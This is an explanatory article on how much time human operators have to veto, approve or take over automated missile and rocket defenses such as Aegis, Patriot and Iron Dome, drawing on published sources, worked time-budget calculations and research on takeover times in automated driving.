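# Can a human take over an automated missile or rocket defense in the time available?

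## What does it mean for a person to take over a missile defense?

Missile and rocket defenses are weapons that find an incoming missile, rocket, shell or aircraft by radar and destroy it in the air. *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), traces the first automatic one to the Second World War and counts at least 89 countries that have such systems. Examples include Aegis, the combat system of US Navy cruisers and destroyers; Patriot, the US Army's long-range missile battery; Iron Dome, Israel's defense against short-range rockets; and Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that protects a ship at close range. The US Army uses a land version of Phalanx for counter-rocket, artillery and mortar defense (C-RAM), which shoots down short-range projectiles near their target.

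Militaries intend all of these systems to run under human supervision. According to SIPRI, a commander decides to switch the system on, watches it, and can stop it at any time. Taking over can mean stopping a shot, as when an operator sees the system about to fire at something that may be a friendly aircraft. It can also mean firing when the system does not, as when a rocket is falling toward a town. These two tasks demand very different things of the operator. Joanna van der Merwe, writing for CEPA, a policy institute, describes how a system could fail to fire. Iron Dome works within pre-programmed parameters, and a large enough barrage, or rockets with very short flight times, can exceed them. Soldiers then have to step in.

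### The engagement, step by step

An engagement is the sequence from detecting an object to firing at it and checking the result. A search radar detects a reflection. The computer then joins successive reflections into a track, a running record of one object's position, speed and assigned identity. The operator usually sees the track on a screen rather than the object itself, so a wrong identity is hard to notice.

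The computer next identifies the object, relying mainly on its trajectory and velocity, SIPRI reports. Crews also load the flight paths of civilian and friendly military aircraft into the system to mark zones where it is safe to fire. Many missile defenses add IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. IFF can confirm only friends, because an aircraft that doesn't answer may be hostile or may be a friend with a broken transponder. Close-in guns seldom carry IFF. The Phalanx computer instead checks whether the object is getting closer, whether its predicted path will hit the ship, and how fast it is moving. It engages only objects within a speed range that the crew can adjust.

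The system then ranks the threats and assigns a weapon to each. Iron Dome predicts where each rocket will land and, as CSIS's *Iron Dome (Israel)* explains, ignores those that will fall on open ground. Defense Update's *Iron Dome Battle management Demonstrated* reports that the system computes more than 800 possible intercepts for each remaining rocket within a few seconds. It weighs launchers and interceptors against no-fire zones and the safety of friendly aircraft nearby.

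Whether a person or the computer controls firing depends on the mode. Checking whether the target was destroyed can also be automatic, as it is on Phalanx, according to the U.S. Navy. On Patriot, an operator can still abort the missile in flight, according to Hawley (2017) in *Patriot Wars*. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had followed Patriot for more than 35 years, also describes what people contribute earlier in the sequence. After the radar detects and classifies an object, the crew adds outside information and context, then applies the rules of engagement. A supervisor who has only the information the computer has already used adds little.

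### What each system does if nobody acts

In Patriot, the simplest case, the semi-automatic mode fires only after an operator authorizes the engagement, while the automatic mode fires unless an operator halts it. Hawley traces the logic of the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there would be few friendly aircraft. Patriot works lower down, in cluttered airspace, and the first guidance to crews was not to use the automatic mode. They used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 because ballistic missile engagements were too complex and too short for direct human participation. Hawley's main complaint is that the automatic mode gives an operator few points at which to influence an engagement once it is under way.

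Aegis gives its crew finer control. Scharre (2018), in *Army of None*, describes four settings after a visit to the Navy's Aegis training center. In manual, people carry out the engagement. Semi-Auto computes part of the firing solution and Auto SM computes more of it, but both still need a human action before a missile launches. Only Auto-Special fires by itself at any target that meets its parameters. The crew chooses among these settings through "doctrine", a set of programmed rules written and tested in advance. One rule can keep a person in charge of engagements against aircraft while another lets the computer fire at cruise missiles. NAVSEA, the command that builds the Navy's ships, praises Aegis automation for reducing dependence on the operator, but the training center's commander, Captain Pete Galluch, told Scharre, "You want the man in the loop as much as possible." Galluch was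 comfortable sailing for months with no doctrine active, and reserved Auto-Special for attacks that would overwhelm a watch of ten or twelve people.

There is less public information on Phalanx, and the sources do not quite agree. SIPRI assumes that close-in guns normally fire without waiting for consent, since they are the last line of defense, but warns that information is scarce. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) quotes a British defense minister who told Parliament in 2014 that, even with Phalanx, a human must authorize weapons release. Both can be true if "authorize" includes switching the gun to automatic, but the minister's answer does not make clear whether it does. The public record on C-RAM is even less clear. *Last line of defense*, a page from the manufacturer RTX, mentions control stations where operators can track and identify targets before engagement, but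 not whether the gun waits for them.

Sources disagree most openly about the operator's role in Iron Dome. Defense Update describes a system that displays its preferred intercept and launches once the operator gives permission. An Iron Dome operator gives much the same account in Israel Today's *Everything You Wanted Know About Israel’s Iron Dome*, which adds that the final decision always rests with the soldiers. Ynetnews, an Israeli news site, profiles officers who have seconds to decide whether to approve an interception. By contrast, Richemond-Barak and Feinberg (2016), in *The Irony of the Iron Dome*, write that systems of this class can identify, track and engage targets without human interference. *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, a 2023 journal article, says Iron Dome has a "completely autonomous defensive mode".

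Most of this disagreement is probably between what crews do and what the equipment can do. The first group of sources describes what crews do. Richemond-Barak and Feinberg, who are making a legal argument, describe what the equipment can do, and they cite with approval the label "human-supervised" for the same systems. SIPRI's account is consistent with both, since it says the choice of mode depends on the threat and the circumstances. The word "always" in the Israel Today article deserves some caution, because the same article calls the interceptor heat-seeking, while CSIS lists a radar seeker. Most likely, Iron Dome can fire on its own, but its crews ordinarily approve each shot. How often they let it fire on its own is not publicly established.

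### Four ways to intervene

The lightest intervention is a veto, in which a person stops a machine that would otherwise fire. On an Aegis ship, a person can do this with a key, because the weapons receive no voltage until someone inserts it into the Fire Inhibit Switch and turns it to green. Scharre watched a demonstration in which Auto-Special was active but nothing could launch because the key was at red. A veto takes one movement and at least one reason for doubt, but a correct veto takes more, since stopping a shot at a real missile may lead to the deaths of people the battery is there to protect.

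Under approval, the machine proposes an engagement and fires only if a person consents. The movement is as small as for a veto, but the person needs a reason to shoot, not just a reason to hesitate. Bode and Watts argue that approval and veto merge under time pressure, because when the system runs at machine speed, the need for approval becomes in practice a short window for objecting. That seems right about the quality of the judgment but less right about the outcome, because if the crew freezes, the system fires under veto but not under approval.

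Changing the mode is harder because it affects every track the mode covers, not just the doubtful one. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a primer for Army air defenders, calls this "trading control," a term from the engineer Thomas Sheridan. A Patriot operator who switches to automatic for a ballistic missile gives control to the computer, and somebody has to judge when to take it back. That person must know which mode the system is in, what the new mode will do with the other tracks on the screen, and whether they have the authority to switch modes. On Aegis, only the captain may activate weapons doctrine, unless the captain has delegated that power in writing to the tactical action officer on watch.

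In a manual takeover, a person identifies and engages targets in place of the machine. In the manual demonstration that Scharre saw, three sailors built the firing solution and reported each step as they finished it. The captain then ordered the key to green and gave the order to fire, and a sailor pressed the button. The crew was prepared and faced one simulated target. Galluch thought manual control works well against one or two threats but breaks down when a ship has helicopters to launch, small boats to fight and cruise missiles arriving from several directions.

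When a system fails to fire, the operator has no shot to veto and no proposed shot to approve. Only the two harder options remain, changing the mode or running the engagement by hand, and the operator first has to notice that something is missing from the screen.

### Bainbridge's argument

All four interventions begin from supervisory control, in which a person sets up, monitors and may override a machine that does the task itself. Hawley and colleagues sort the difficulties of this role into loss of situation awareness and decay of skill, which researchers together call the out-of-the-loop problem. The primer adopts Mica Endsley's definition of situation awareness, which has three levels: perceiving what is present, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. An operator who reads that a track is climbing has the first level. The second is realizing that a climbing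 object on a civil air route is probably an airliner, and the third is foreseeing that it will pass overhead. A glance at a display may give the operator only the first level.

The classic account of why supervisors lose this awareness is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper by a psychologist at University College London. It is about chemical plants, power stations and flight decks, not weapons. *The ironies of ‘human factors’* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) describes an irony in this sense as a solution that enlarges the problem it was meant to solve.

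Bainbridge describes a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable and automates whatever can be automated. This leaves the operator with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate, often with little support for doing them. Usually, those tasks are to watch the machine and take over when it goes wrong.

Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. Bainbridge argues that an experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring may have become an inexperienced one. Knowledge fades too, because people most easily recall what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing the result. The first supervisors of automated plants relied on their experience of running them by hand, which their successors would not have. Yet a person takes over when something is already wrong, and at that moment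 needs more skill and a lighter workload than average.

Bainbridge's most relevant point for missile defense is that someone who must act quickly after a period of monitoring has to act on minimum information. An operator in active control has a mental picture of the current state of the process, made up of predictions and decisions already worked out rather than raw readings. Bainbridge calls this working storage, and it takes time to build. Operators of manual plants would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

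Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Vigilance studies have shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual watch for more than about half an hour over a display on which very little happens. Alarms can replace this visual watch, but someone must then notice when an alarm fails. Bainbridge's deeper objection is that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task." Engineers install the computer because it decides faster than a person, weighs more factors and applies more exact criteria, so no person can check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The supervisor can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable, and if human judgment was not good enough to make those decisions, it is unclear on what basis a person could accept or reject them.

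Air defense is in one respect a worse case than the industrial plants Bainbridge wrote about, because a missile battery has no safe state. Many plants do, and Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown wherever shutting down is simple and cheap. Holding fire is safe if the object is an airliner but may be fatal if it is a missile, and the supervisor does not know which it is. Bainbridge also saw no useful role for the operator in failures that unfold within a few seconds. The response had to be automatic and reliable, and if that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, nobody should build the plant.

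In another respect the argument is weaker here, because it shows that a person cannot recheck the computer's work from the same data, and a supervisor may not need to. A radio call from a neighboring unit, or the knowledge that friendly jets are due back along a certain route, can be enough to justify a veto. Hawley assigns this outside context to the crew. Scharre defends supervision on similar grounds. In the U.S. Army's *Critical Thinking with Paul Scharre*, he calls an Aegis ship on full Auto-Special with nobody aboard "a very different world" from one with people there to turn it off. In principle, a supervisor could be unable to audit the machine, as Bainbridge argues, and still be able to interrupt it, as Scharre maintains. Whether the interruption comes for a good reason, and soon enough, depends on how quickly a person can connect the outside fact with the right track.

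### Measuring the time

Four terms make that question measurable. The time budget is the number of seconds a person has to act before action can no longer change the outcome. Takeover time runs from an alert or handover to the person's first deliberate action. Recovery time is what the person needs to understand the situation well enough to judge it, and it is usually longer. The takeover buffer is the difference between the first two:

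takeover buffer = time budget − takeover time

When the buffer is negative, the person cannot act in time. Even with a positive buffer, they may have to act before they understand the situation. Suppose, for illustration, that the time budget is 20 seconds, takeover time is 5 seconds and recovery time is 30 seconds. The buffer is 15 seconds, so the operator could press the button in time, but they would have to do so at least 10 seconds before they understood the situation well enough to know whether they should.

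The time budget also depends on the type of intervention. A Patriot operator can still veto an engagement after launch, for as long as the operator can abort the missile. Approval and manual takeover have to come early enough for the interceptor to reach its target. Manual takeover also requires further steps after the first deliberate action, so its buffer has to cover those steps too. Takeover time starts with an alert, but a system that has mislabeled an aircraft with high confidence doesn't give one. The operator then has to notice the error unprompted, which uses up part of the time budget before takeover time begins.

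## How many seconds does each defense leave for a human decision?

A crew can use only the part of a threat's flight that the radar, the launcher and the interceptor do not use up. For one threat and one shot:

time budget = threat's remaining flight time − time to detect and track it − launch delay − interceptor flight time

The remaining flight time starts when the threat comes within the radar's reach. It ends at the last useful intercept point, the nearest place to the target where destroying the threat still protects the target, so it is a little shorter than the time to impact. The launch delay runs from the order to fire until the interceptor leaves the launcher. The crew must give the order early enough to allow for both this delay and the interceptor's flight to the threat.

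This is how long a crew has to approve a launch, since it can wait until the last useful moment. An operator may have less time to veto one, because in automatic mode the system can fire as soon as it has calculated a shot. The operator then has only the seconds between the track appearing and the system firing.

### A low-flying cruise missile

Against a missile that skims the sea, the curve of the Earth sets the limit. A ship's radar cannot detect the missile until it comes over the horizon, however powerful the radar is. A standard approximation gives the distance:

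radar horizon in km ≈ 4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height), with heights in meters

In this example, the radar is 20 m above the water and the missile flies at 5 m, so the horizon is 4.12 × (4.47 + 2.24), or about 27.6 km. The example also assumes that tracking and launch together take 10 seconds, that the last useful intercept point is 5 km from the ship, and that the interceptor averages 900 m/s. The table shows the time budget for a subsonic missile and for one three times as fast.

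| Step (illustration) | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Missile flies from 27.6 km to 5 km | 75.5 s | 25.2 s |
| Tracking and launch | −10 s | −10 s |
| Interceptor flies 5 km | −5.6 s | −5.6 s |
| Time budget | about 60 s | about 10 s |

Tripling the missile's speed cuts the time left for a human decision to a sixth, because tracking, launch and interceptor flight still take 15.6 seconds. Raising the radar from 20 m to 30 m extends the horizon by about 4 km, which adds 14 seconds against the slow missile but fewer than 5 against the fast one.

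A captain who wants time for a second shot has to fire the first one earlier. If the first intercept has to happen at 10 km instead of 5 km, the time left for a human decision falls to about 38 seconds against the slow missile and −1.5 seconds against the fast one. The negative figure means the ship would have to fire before anyone could make a decision.

### Cooper's 75 seconds

The best-known real figures come from Vice Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the US Fifth Fleet when Houthi forces in Yemen began attacking ships in the Red Sea. He told CBS at the end of January 2024 that a Houthi missile hits about 75 seconds after launch, and that a destroyer captain has "about 9 to 15 seconds" to decide whether to shoot it down (quoted in The Palestine Chronicle, 2024). He repeated the 9 to 15 second figure on 60 Minutes in February (Rev, *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea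 Attacks Transcript*). Commander Justin Smith, captain of the destroyer USS Mason, gave the same figure in that broadcast and added that the crew can see the missiles one to two minutes out.

The 75 seconds can't apply to every launch. Cooper put the speed of these missiles at about 3,000 miles an hour, so one would travel about 60 miles in that time. According to the broadcast, some have a range of about 300 miles, which would take six minutes to cover at that speed. The 75 seconds therefore fits a missile fired from fairly close range, and Smith's one to two minutes may include longer shots.

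Neither officer explained what happens to the rest of the time. The formula suggests that the crew loses seconds at the start, before the ship is tracking the missile and can tell where it is going, and loses more at the end, because the interceptor must launch well before impact.

To illustrate, suppose the ship needs 18 seconds after the launch to detect and track the missile and 3 seconds to launch an interceptor, and that the last useful intercept point is 20 seconds short of impact, which at Cooper's speed is about 27 km from the ship. *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Air and Missile Defense (AMD)* (Jones, Kress and colleagues, 2020) lists a speed of 72 km a minute for the Navy's Standard Missile 2, so the interceptor would need about 22 seconds to reach that point. That leaves 75 − 18 − 3 − 20 − 22 = 12 seconds for a human decision. Other assumptions would give other answers,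 so this calculation shows only that Cooper's two figures are compatible. It doesn't show how a real destroyer spends its time.

Even the 9 to 15 seconds may not be available for making a decision. *USS Carney had ‘seconds’ to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles* (Nieberg, 2024) reports a similar range of 9 to 20 seconds "from start to finish" from Commander Jeremy Robertson, whose ship had just returned from the Red Sea. In that time, the crew works out whether the missile is inbound and whether the ship can reach it, then makes sure nobody is on the open deck.

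Robertson's list doesn't include identifying the object. A ballistic missile coming out of Yemen at five times the speed of sound looks like nothing else. "When a missile gets fired, I know what that is," a serving officer says in *Red Sea Attacks Are Testing Combat Information Centers Aboard U.S. Navy Warships* (Ziezulewicz, 2025). Fifteen seconds may be enough to confirm a decision that the captain has largely made in advance, but it is much less adequate for discovering that the computer has misidentified a track.

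### Flight time, warning time and decision time

Cooper separated the missile's flight from the captain's decision, but many accounts do not. Published figures for "the time available" can mean any of three durations. Flight time runs from the threat's launch to its impact. Warning time runs from detection, or from the siren, to impact. Decision time is the part in which a person can still decide whether to fire, so it is the closest published equivalent to the time budget.

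**Aegis.** The gap between flight time and warning time is widest for fast missiles fired from far away. Jones and colleagues calculate that China's DF-17, a hypersonic missile, would take about 12 minutes to fly 2,500 km. They put the Aegis radar's range at 310 km, which the missile would cross in the last 90 seconds. Unless another sensor passes on the missile's track earlier, the ship's crew would have at most those 90 seconds to respond.

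**Patriot.** In June 2025, American and Qatari Patriot crews defended Al Udeid Air Base in Qatar against Iranian ballistic missiles. General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, said afterwards that the American crews had about two minutes to respond, according to Israel National News. At the same press conference, he said they "had only seconds to make complex decisions," as quoted in 256 Today's *Defending Iranian missile attack ‘largest single Patriot engagement in US military history’*. These statements are consistent if the two minutes are warning time and the seconds are decision time. Two minutes is also physically plausible. For example, a missile at the speed that Jones and colleagues list for Iran's Khalij Fars would cross Patriot's 100 km detection range in about 97 seconds.

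An Israeli Patriot officer told Ynetnews that firing at an unidentified aircraft, a different task from stopping a missile or rocket, can last between 10 and 45 seconds. In this officer's case, that included a radio call to the commander of the air force for permission. The range measures how long the engagement took, not how long the crew could have taken. A shorter Patriot engagement, the 2003 shootdown of a British Tornado, took less than ten seconds from detection to impact, according to ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, a 2026 policy article.

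The same article puts the time for human supervision of both Aegis and Patriot in the "low single-digit seconds." It offers no measurement, and the destroyer captains report much longer times. Their reports are better evidence for Aegis, at least against ballistic missiles.

**Iron Dome.** The Israeli military's *The Faces Behind the Success of the Iron Dome* describes soldiers who decided in less than seven seconds whether to intercept a rocket during the 2014 Gaza conflict. In The Jerusalem Post's *From North to South, these Iron Dome teams allowed Israel to control*, an officer responsible for the Haifa region said that some incidents leave "only three to five seconds to consider all the issues and to fire," while others allow more. The officer can tell from the rocket's trajectory whether there is more time.

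DW's *How Israel's air defense system works* puts the time civilians have to find shelter at 15 to 90 seconds, depending on how far they live from Gaza. The crew has less time, because it has to fire early enough for the interceptor to meet the rocket in the air. The flight is also too short for anyone to come and help. A second officer, who was asleep in a nearby room when the attack of October 7, 2023 began, told the Jerusalem Post that running to the battery took about 45 seconds. Some of the first rockets could have landed by then.

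**C-RAM.** No published source gives a decision time for C-RAM against mortars. Jacqueline Viteznik writes in ARI that these systems intercept "within seconds of radar detection," and she attributes this limit to physics. She proposes a minimum of five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the shot, but exempts C-RAM.

The window may not always be that small. In an example with assumed figures, a mortar bomb stays in the air for 25 seconds, the radar needs 8 seconds to track it, and the gun has to open fire 6 seconds before impact, which leaves 11 seconds for a person to decide. A shorter flight could leave no time at all. In 11 seconds, a person could check whether a friendly helicopter was in the line of fire, but there would be little point in checking whether the target was really a bomb.

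The **Phalanx** gun is the last layer of a ship's defense and fires at threats that the ship's missiles have missed. Rev's transcript describes an American destroyer in the Red Sea that used it against a Houthi cruise missile one mile away. The broadcast did not give the missile's speed, but a missile at 300 m/s would cover that mile in 5.4 seconds, and one at 900 m/s would cover it in 1.8. At the speed given by Jones and colleagues, the gun's shells take about 1.4 seconds to travel a mile. A person can still affect the outcome, but mostly by deciding beforehand whether to set the gun to automatic.

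**Slow drones.** An Iranian Shahed-129 drone takes about 58 minutes to fly 170 km, by Jones and colleagues' figures. The warning time is shorter because a low-flying drone stays below the horizon for part of the way. For example, a radar at 20 m could detect a drone flying at 100 m from about 60 km, which leaves around 20 minutes at the Shahed's speed. That is enough time to consult someone, and the Haifa officer described one case in which there was time to call a superior, get permission and shoot down a drone sent to collect intelligence.

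Drones leave the crew the most time to decide, but they are also the hardest threat to identify because they can look like aircraft. The serving officer quoted by Ziezulewicz complained that they "just act like airplanes," and airplanes can be friendly or hostile. In the same article, a former destroyer captain explained that a track at 10,000 feet and 340 knots, heading for the carrier, is probably a returning American jet. A hostile drone may appear at the same bearing and range but somewhat lower, and the radar or the crew can then swap the two tracks.

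**Interceptors in space.** Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, would use interceptors in orbit to destroy long-range missiles while their engines are still burning, which is called boost-phase interception. A missile from North Korea takes about 40 minutes to reach Boston, but the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) finds that boost-phase interception leaves almost no time for a human decision.

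The report gives timelines for intercepting two North Korean missiles. Sensors would detect the liquid-fueled Hwasong-15 about 45 seconds after launch and need another 20 seconds to calculate where to send an interceptor. The interceptor could leave at 65 seconds and would have to arrive by 285 seconds, which gives it 220 seconds to fly. The solid-fueled Hwasong-18 burns out much sooner, so an interceptor could leave at 45 seconds but would have to arrive by 165 seconds, after a flight of at most 120 seconds. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome* gives a similar range, roughly 100 to 200 seconds, for boost-phase interceptors to reach a missile.

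Neither calculation for the Hwasong missiles includes any decision time, which the American Physical Society defines as the time designers add after the first estimate of the missile's path. Operators could use it to check that the object is a long-range missile and not a different type or a decoy, or to resolve doubts about how well their own system is working. Each second spent waiting leaves the interceptor one second less to fly, so the designers must put more interceptors in orbit, closer together.

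The report estimates that to stop ten Hwasong-15s launched together, the United States would need about 4,000 interceptors with no decision time and 5,500 with 30 seconds. For ten Hwasong-18s, the same 30 seconds raises the number from 16,000 to 36,000. The delay matters more in the Hwasong-18 case because it takes up a quarter of a 120-second flight, compared with about a seventh of a 220-second flight in the Hwasong-15 case, and the area an interceptor can cover shrinks roughly with the square of its reach. At the report's cost rates, the extra 1,500 interceptors in the Hwasong-15 case would cost around $29 billion to $49 billion, or about $1 billion or more per second of decision time. Cheaper commercial launches could reduce this considerably.

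The table puts these figures side by side.

| System and threat | Flight time | Warning time | Decision time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis, Houthi anti-ship ballistic missile | About 75 s for a fairly close launch | 1 to 2 min | 9 to 15 s | The Palestine Chronicle; Rev |
| Aegis, DF-17 hypersonic missile | About 12 min | About 90 s | Not published | Jones and colleagues |
| Patriot, ballistic missiles at Al Udeid | Not published | About 2 min | "Only seconds" | Israel National News; 256 Today |
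| Iron Dome, short-range rockets | Not published | 15 to 90 s for civilians | Under 7 s; sometimes 3 to 5 s | DW; IDF; The Jerusalem Post |
| C-RAM, mortar bombs | Not published | Seconds from detection to intercept | Not published | ARI |
| Phalanx, cruise missile one mile away | Not published | 2 to 5 s (illustration) | Not published | Rev, for the distance |
| Various defenses, slow drone | About 58 min over 170 km | About 20 min (illustration) | Sometimes enough to consult a superior | Jones and colleagues; The Jerusalem Post |
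| Space-based interceptors, North Korean long-range missile | About 40 min to Boston | 135 to 240 s from detection to the last possible intercept | 0 s, or 30 s with many more interceptors | American Physical Society |

For ballistic missiles and short-range rockets, a person has somewhere between three and 20 seconds to decide. Most of the decision times come from officers speaking to journalists, and no source describes how anyone measured them, but they agree reasonably well with each other and fit the arithmetic. Recovery time is a separate quantity, and these figures do not show that a crew had understood the situation when the time ran out.

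### How a salvo divides the budget

All of these figures are for one threat at a time. When several arrive together and a person decides on them one after another, the time spent considering one also reduces the time left to decide on the rest.

In the cruise missile example, suppose each decision takes 5 seconds. An officer who has 60 seconds can deal with 12 missiles that appear together, while one who has 10 seconds can deal with two at most. If the officer spends 20 seconds working out whether a doubtful track is a friendly jet, four other missiles go without a decision.

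On October 7, 2023, militants fired around 3,000 rockets at Israel in four hours, according to the officer who ran to the battery. That is an average of one every 4.8 seconds, about as long as an Iron Dome officer may have for a single decision. When asked how it was possible to keep up, the officer answered, "It is all automatic in your head." No one officer had to decide on every rocket, because they fell across the areas of several batteries and the system ignores those heading for open ground. But the rockets did not arrive evenly spaced, so some gaps were shorter than the average.

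Ziezulewicz reports that between 10 and 20 sailors stand watch in the combat information center of an American warship, so they can examine different tracks in parallel, but they still have to agree with each other and with the other ships. Ships share track identities over a data link, and the former destroyer captain warned that one user can force an identity onto a track even if somebody else disagrees. The captain said that checking and rechecking identities is hard with a couple of aircraft, "really hard" with 15, and harder still when there are also missiles and drones.

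Interceptions also add objects to the sky. Caine said the air at Al Udeid was full of Patriot missiles, spent boosters and falling debris. In the Red Sea, sand and weather produce false tracks that seem to approach the ship at 780 knots and then vanish. The former captain said a crew that gets used to dismissing these tracks may eventually dismiss a real missile.

Grigoraș and Mușat, of Romania's Land Forces Academy, argue in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into C-UAS Systems to Match the Modern Warfare Advancements* that this bottleneck already limits defenses against drones. Operators examine each radar track and activate each weapon by hand, and while they deal with one drone, the rest of the swarm can get through. Grigoraș and Mușat would leave the final identification to a person and let the machine choose the weapon and carry out the rest of the engagement. This reserves the operator's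 time for the decision where a person is most likely to know something the machine doesn't. Targets would still queue, because a person has to confirm each identity.

An officer can instead approve tracks in groups, for example everything coming from one direction above a certain speed. One decision then covers the whole salvo, and the officer can use all the available time to make it. But the officer gives almost no individual attention to a friendly aircraft that the computer has wrongly placed in the group. Group approval works best against threats that nothing friendly could plausibly be mistaken for, such as ballistic missiles, and worst against drones.

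The spacing of an attacker's launches matters as much as their number. The American Physical Society notes that a constellation of interceptors needs about 200 seconds for orbital motion to fill the gap left by those it has fired. If launches are at least that far apart, the defense can treat them as a series of single attacks. An attacker who knows this will launch its missiles together. Spacing also matters at sea. Nieberg reports that the destroyer USS Laboon and Navy fighter jets shot down 17 drones and missiles over ten hours on December 26, 2023. That is an average of one every 35 minutes, which is a very different task from facing all 17 at once.

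### A model that gives each step its own time

The formula treats the human decision as a single block of time. In their capstone report, Jones and three fellow master's students at the Naval Postgraduate School divide the engagement into 17 decision steps, from collecting data and classifying the target to choosing a weapon and authorizing a second shot. They then asked how much of this work a computer would have to do for the defense to finish before the threat arrived.

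In the slowest of three cases, early-warning radar detected a Chinese WZ-8 drone 58.65 minutes from its target, and people made every decision. Dividing this time equally gave them 3.45 minutes for each step. In the middle case, a mixed team of people and computers had 9.72 minutes against a DF-21D ballistic missile. In the fastest, an Aegis ship had 1.51 minutes against a DF-17, or a little over 5 seconds per step, and the computer made every decision.

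For the middle case, the team first chose how much to automate according to risk. The computer collected data and updated tracks by itself, while people kept more control over steps where an error could be disastrous, such as checking for nearby friendly forces. In all 1,000 simulated engagements, the missile got through before the crew had selected an attack option. The team then raised the automation of six steps, including the two it had rated riskiest to hand over, the check for friendly forces and the choice of attack. With those changes, the defense succeeded in all 1,000 runs. In the fastest case, full automation succeeded in 835 of 1,000 runs.

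These results are not strong evidence that people are too slow, because they depend on how the model sets human speed. The team did not time any operators. It used 3.45 minutes per step because that was what the slow drone allowed, then carried that figure over into the middle case as the speed of a person working without a computer. At that speed, one human step takes longer than ten complete engagements as Robertson describes them. A model with faster people might have defeated the missile at the original level of automation. The all-human crew's success against the drone doesn't show that people are fast enough either, since the team chose the human times to fit the drone's flight.

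The simulation also favors the defense in other ways. It includes only one threat, flying straight at constant speed, and assumes that the sensors always detect it and every shot hits. Some of the inputs are also doubtful. For example, the report gives the DF-21D, a medium-range missile, an intercontinental range of 12,000 km. The report recommends measuring real human decision times and simulating several engagements at once.

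The sequence of steps is more convincing than the totals. Each step has to wait for the one before it, so a delay anywhere leaves less time for everything that follows. Choosing an attack option comes late, so the person responsible for it gets only the time left over from the earlier steps. If the crew spends an extra 10 seconds classifying a track, that person has 10 fewer seconds to choose.

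## How long do people need to understand a situation after automation hands it back?

Most measurements of how long people need come from research on automated cars. Carmakers sell systems that steer and control speed until they meet something they can't handle, so someone has to decide how early the car should warn its driver. Mercedes-Benz gives drivers 10 seconds, according to *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025). The problem is also easy to study, because any licensed driver can take part and simulator crashes injure no one. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 experiments, nearly all in simulators. Trained operators at a military console may be faster or slower than these drivers.

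In a typical experiment, the driver reads, plays a game or does a memory task while the car drives itself. The car then issues a takeover request, usually a sound and an on-screen message, and the driver takes the wheel. Most researchers measure takeover time by recording when the driver first brakes or steers. Far fewer test what the driver has noticed about the surrounding traffic, although recovery time depends on this.

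### Time to act

Zhang and colleagues measure takeover time from the takeover request, or from the hazard if the car gives no request. The 129 experiments tested 4,556 people and produced 520 average takeover times, one for each experimental condition. These averages range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

The two ends of this range come from very different tasks. In one of the fastest experiments, drivers took an average of 0.87 seconds to brake when a red stop sign appeared. In the slowest, the car gave a 60-second countdown and drivers took over after an average of 19.8 seconds, presumably because they had no reason to hurry.

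Many experiments compared two conditions directly, which shows how much a single factor changes the average. The table lists the main effects Zhang and colleagues found. An asterisk marks effects that come from five or fewer experiments.

| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device, such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed before the request* | +1.19 s |
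| Other traffic nearby* | +0.49 s |
| Looking at something else, with hands free | +0.29 s |
| Driver can anticipate the request* | −0.54 s |
| Car gives a request, rather than none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover, rather than first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration, rather than a visual signal alone* | −1.41 s |

Age had no consistent effect on takeover time, even in experiments that compared people in their twenties with people around 70. Tasks that occupied only the driver's hearing or memory had no significant effect on it either. But in the simulator experiment by Liang and colleagues, drivers came closer to a collision when their memory task was harder. Mental load seems to affect the quality of a takeover more than its speed, so a quick first action is weak evidence that the driver has understood the traffic.

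Practice effects suggest that the published averages are too low for a real surprise. Drivers were a second faster at their second takeover, and 92 of the 129 experiments put the same people through several conditions. Data from real cars suggest the opposite. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, cites 1,143 takeovers in cars from four manufacturers. The manufacturers' averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, and the overall average was 1.14 seconds by the review's calculation.

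### Why averages mislead

An average takeover time doesn't show how long the slowest drivers need. University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) describes an experiment in which Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 people to take over on a simulated motorway at 70 mph. The requests came at random intervals of 30 to 45 seconds, and nothing was wrong on the road. Drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. Stanton advised designers to allow for this whole range rather than the mean or median.

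Takeover times have a long right tail. Nobody can react in less than a few tenths of a second, but a distracted or hesitant person can take almost any amount of time. The few slowest people raise the mean, so most people are faster than the mean.

To illustrate, the review by Liang and colleagues lists an experiment in which young drivers were reading when the request came. Their average takeover time was 3.61 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.79 seconds. If the individual times followed a lognormal distribution, a common shape for data with a long right tail, the results would be:

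| Time budget (illustration) | Takeovers that would come too late |
|---|---|
| 3.61 s, the average | about 41% |
| 7 s | about 5% |
| 9.6 s | about 1% |

If a designer allowed only the average time, two in five drivers would have too little. Allowing 7 seconds, a common choice in experiments, would still be too short for one in 20.

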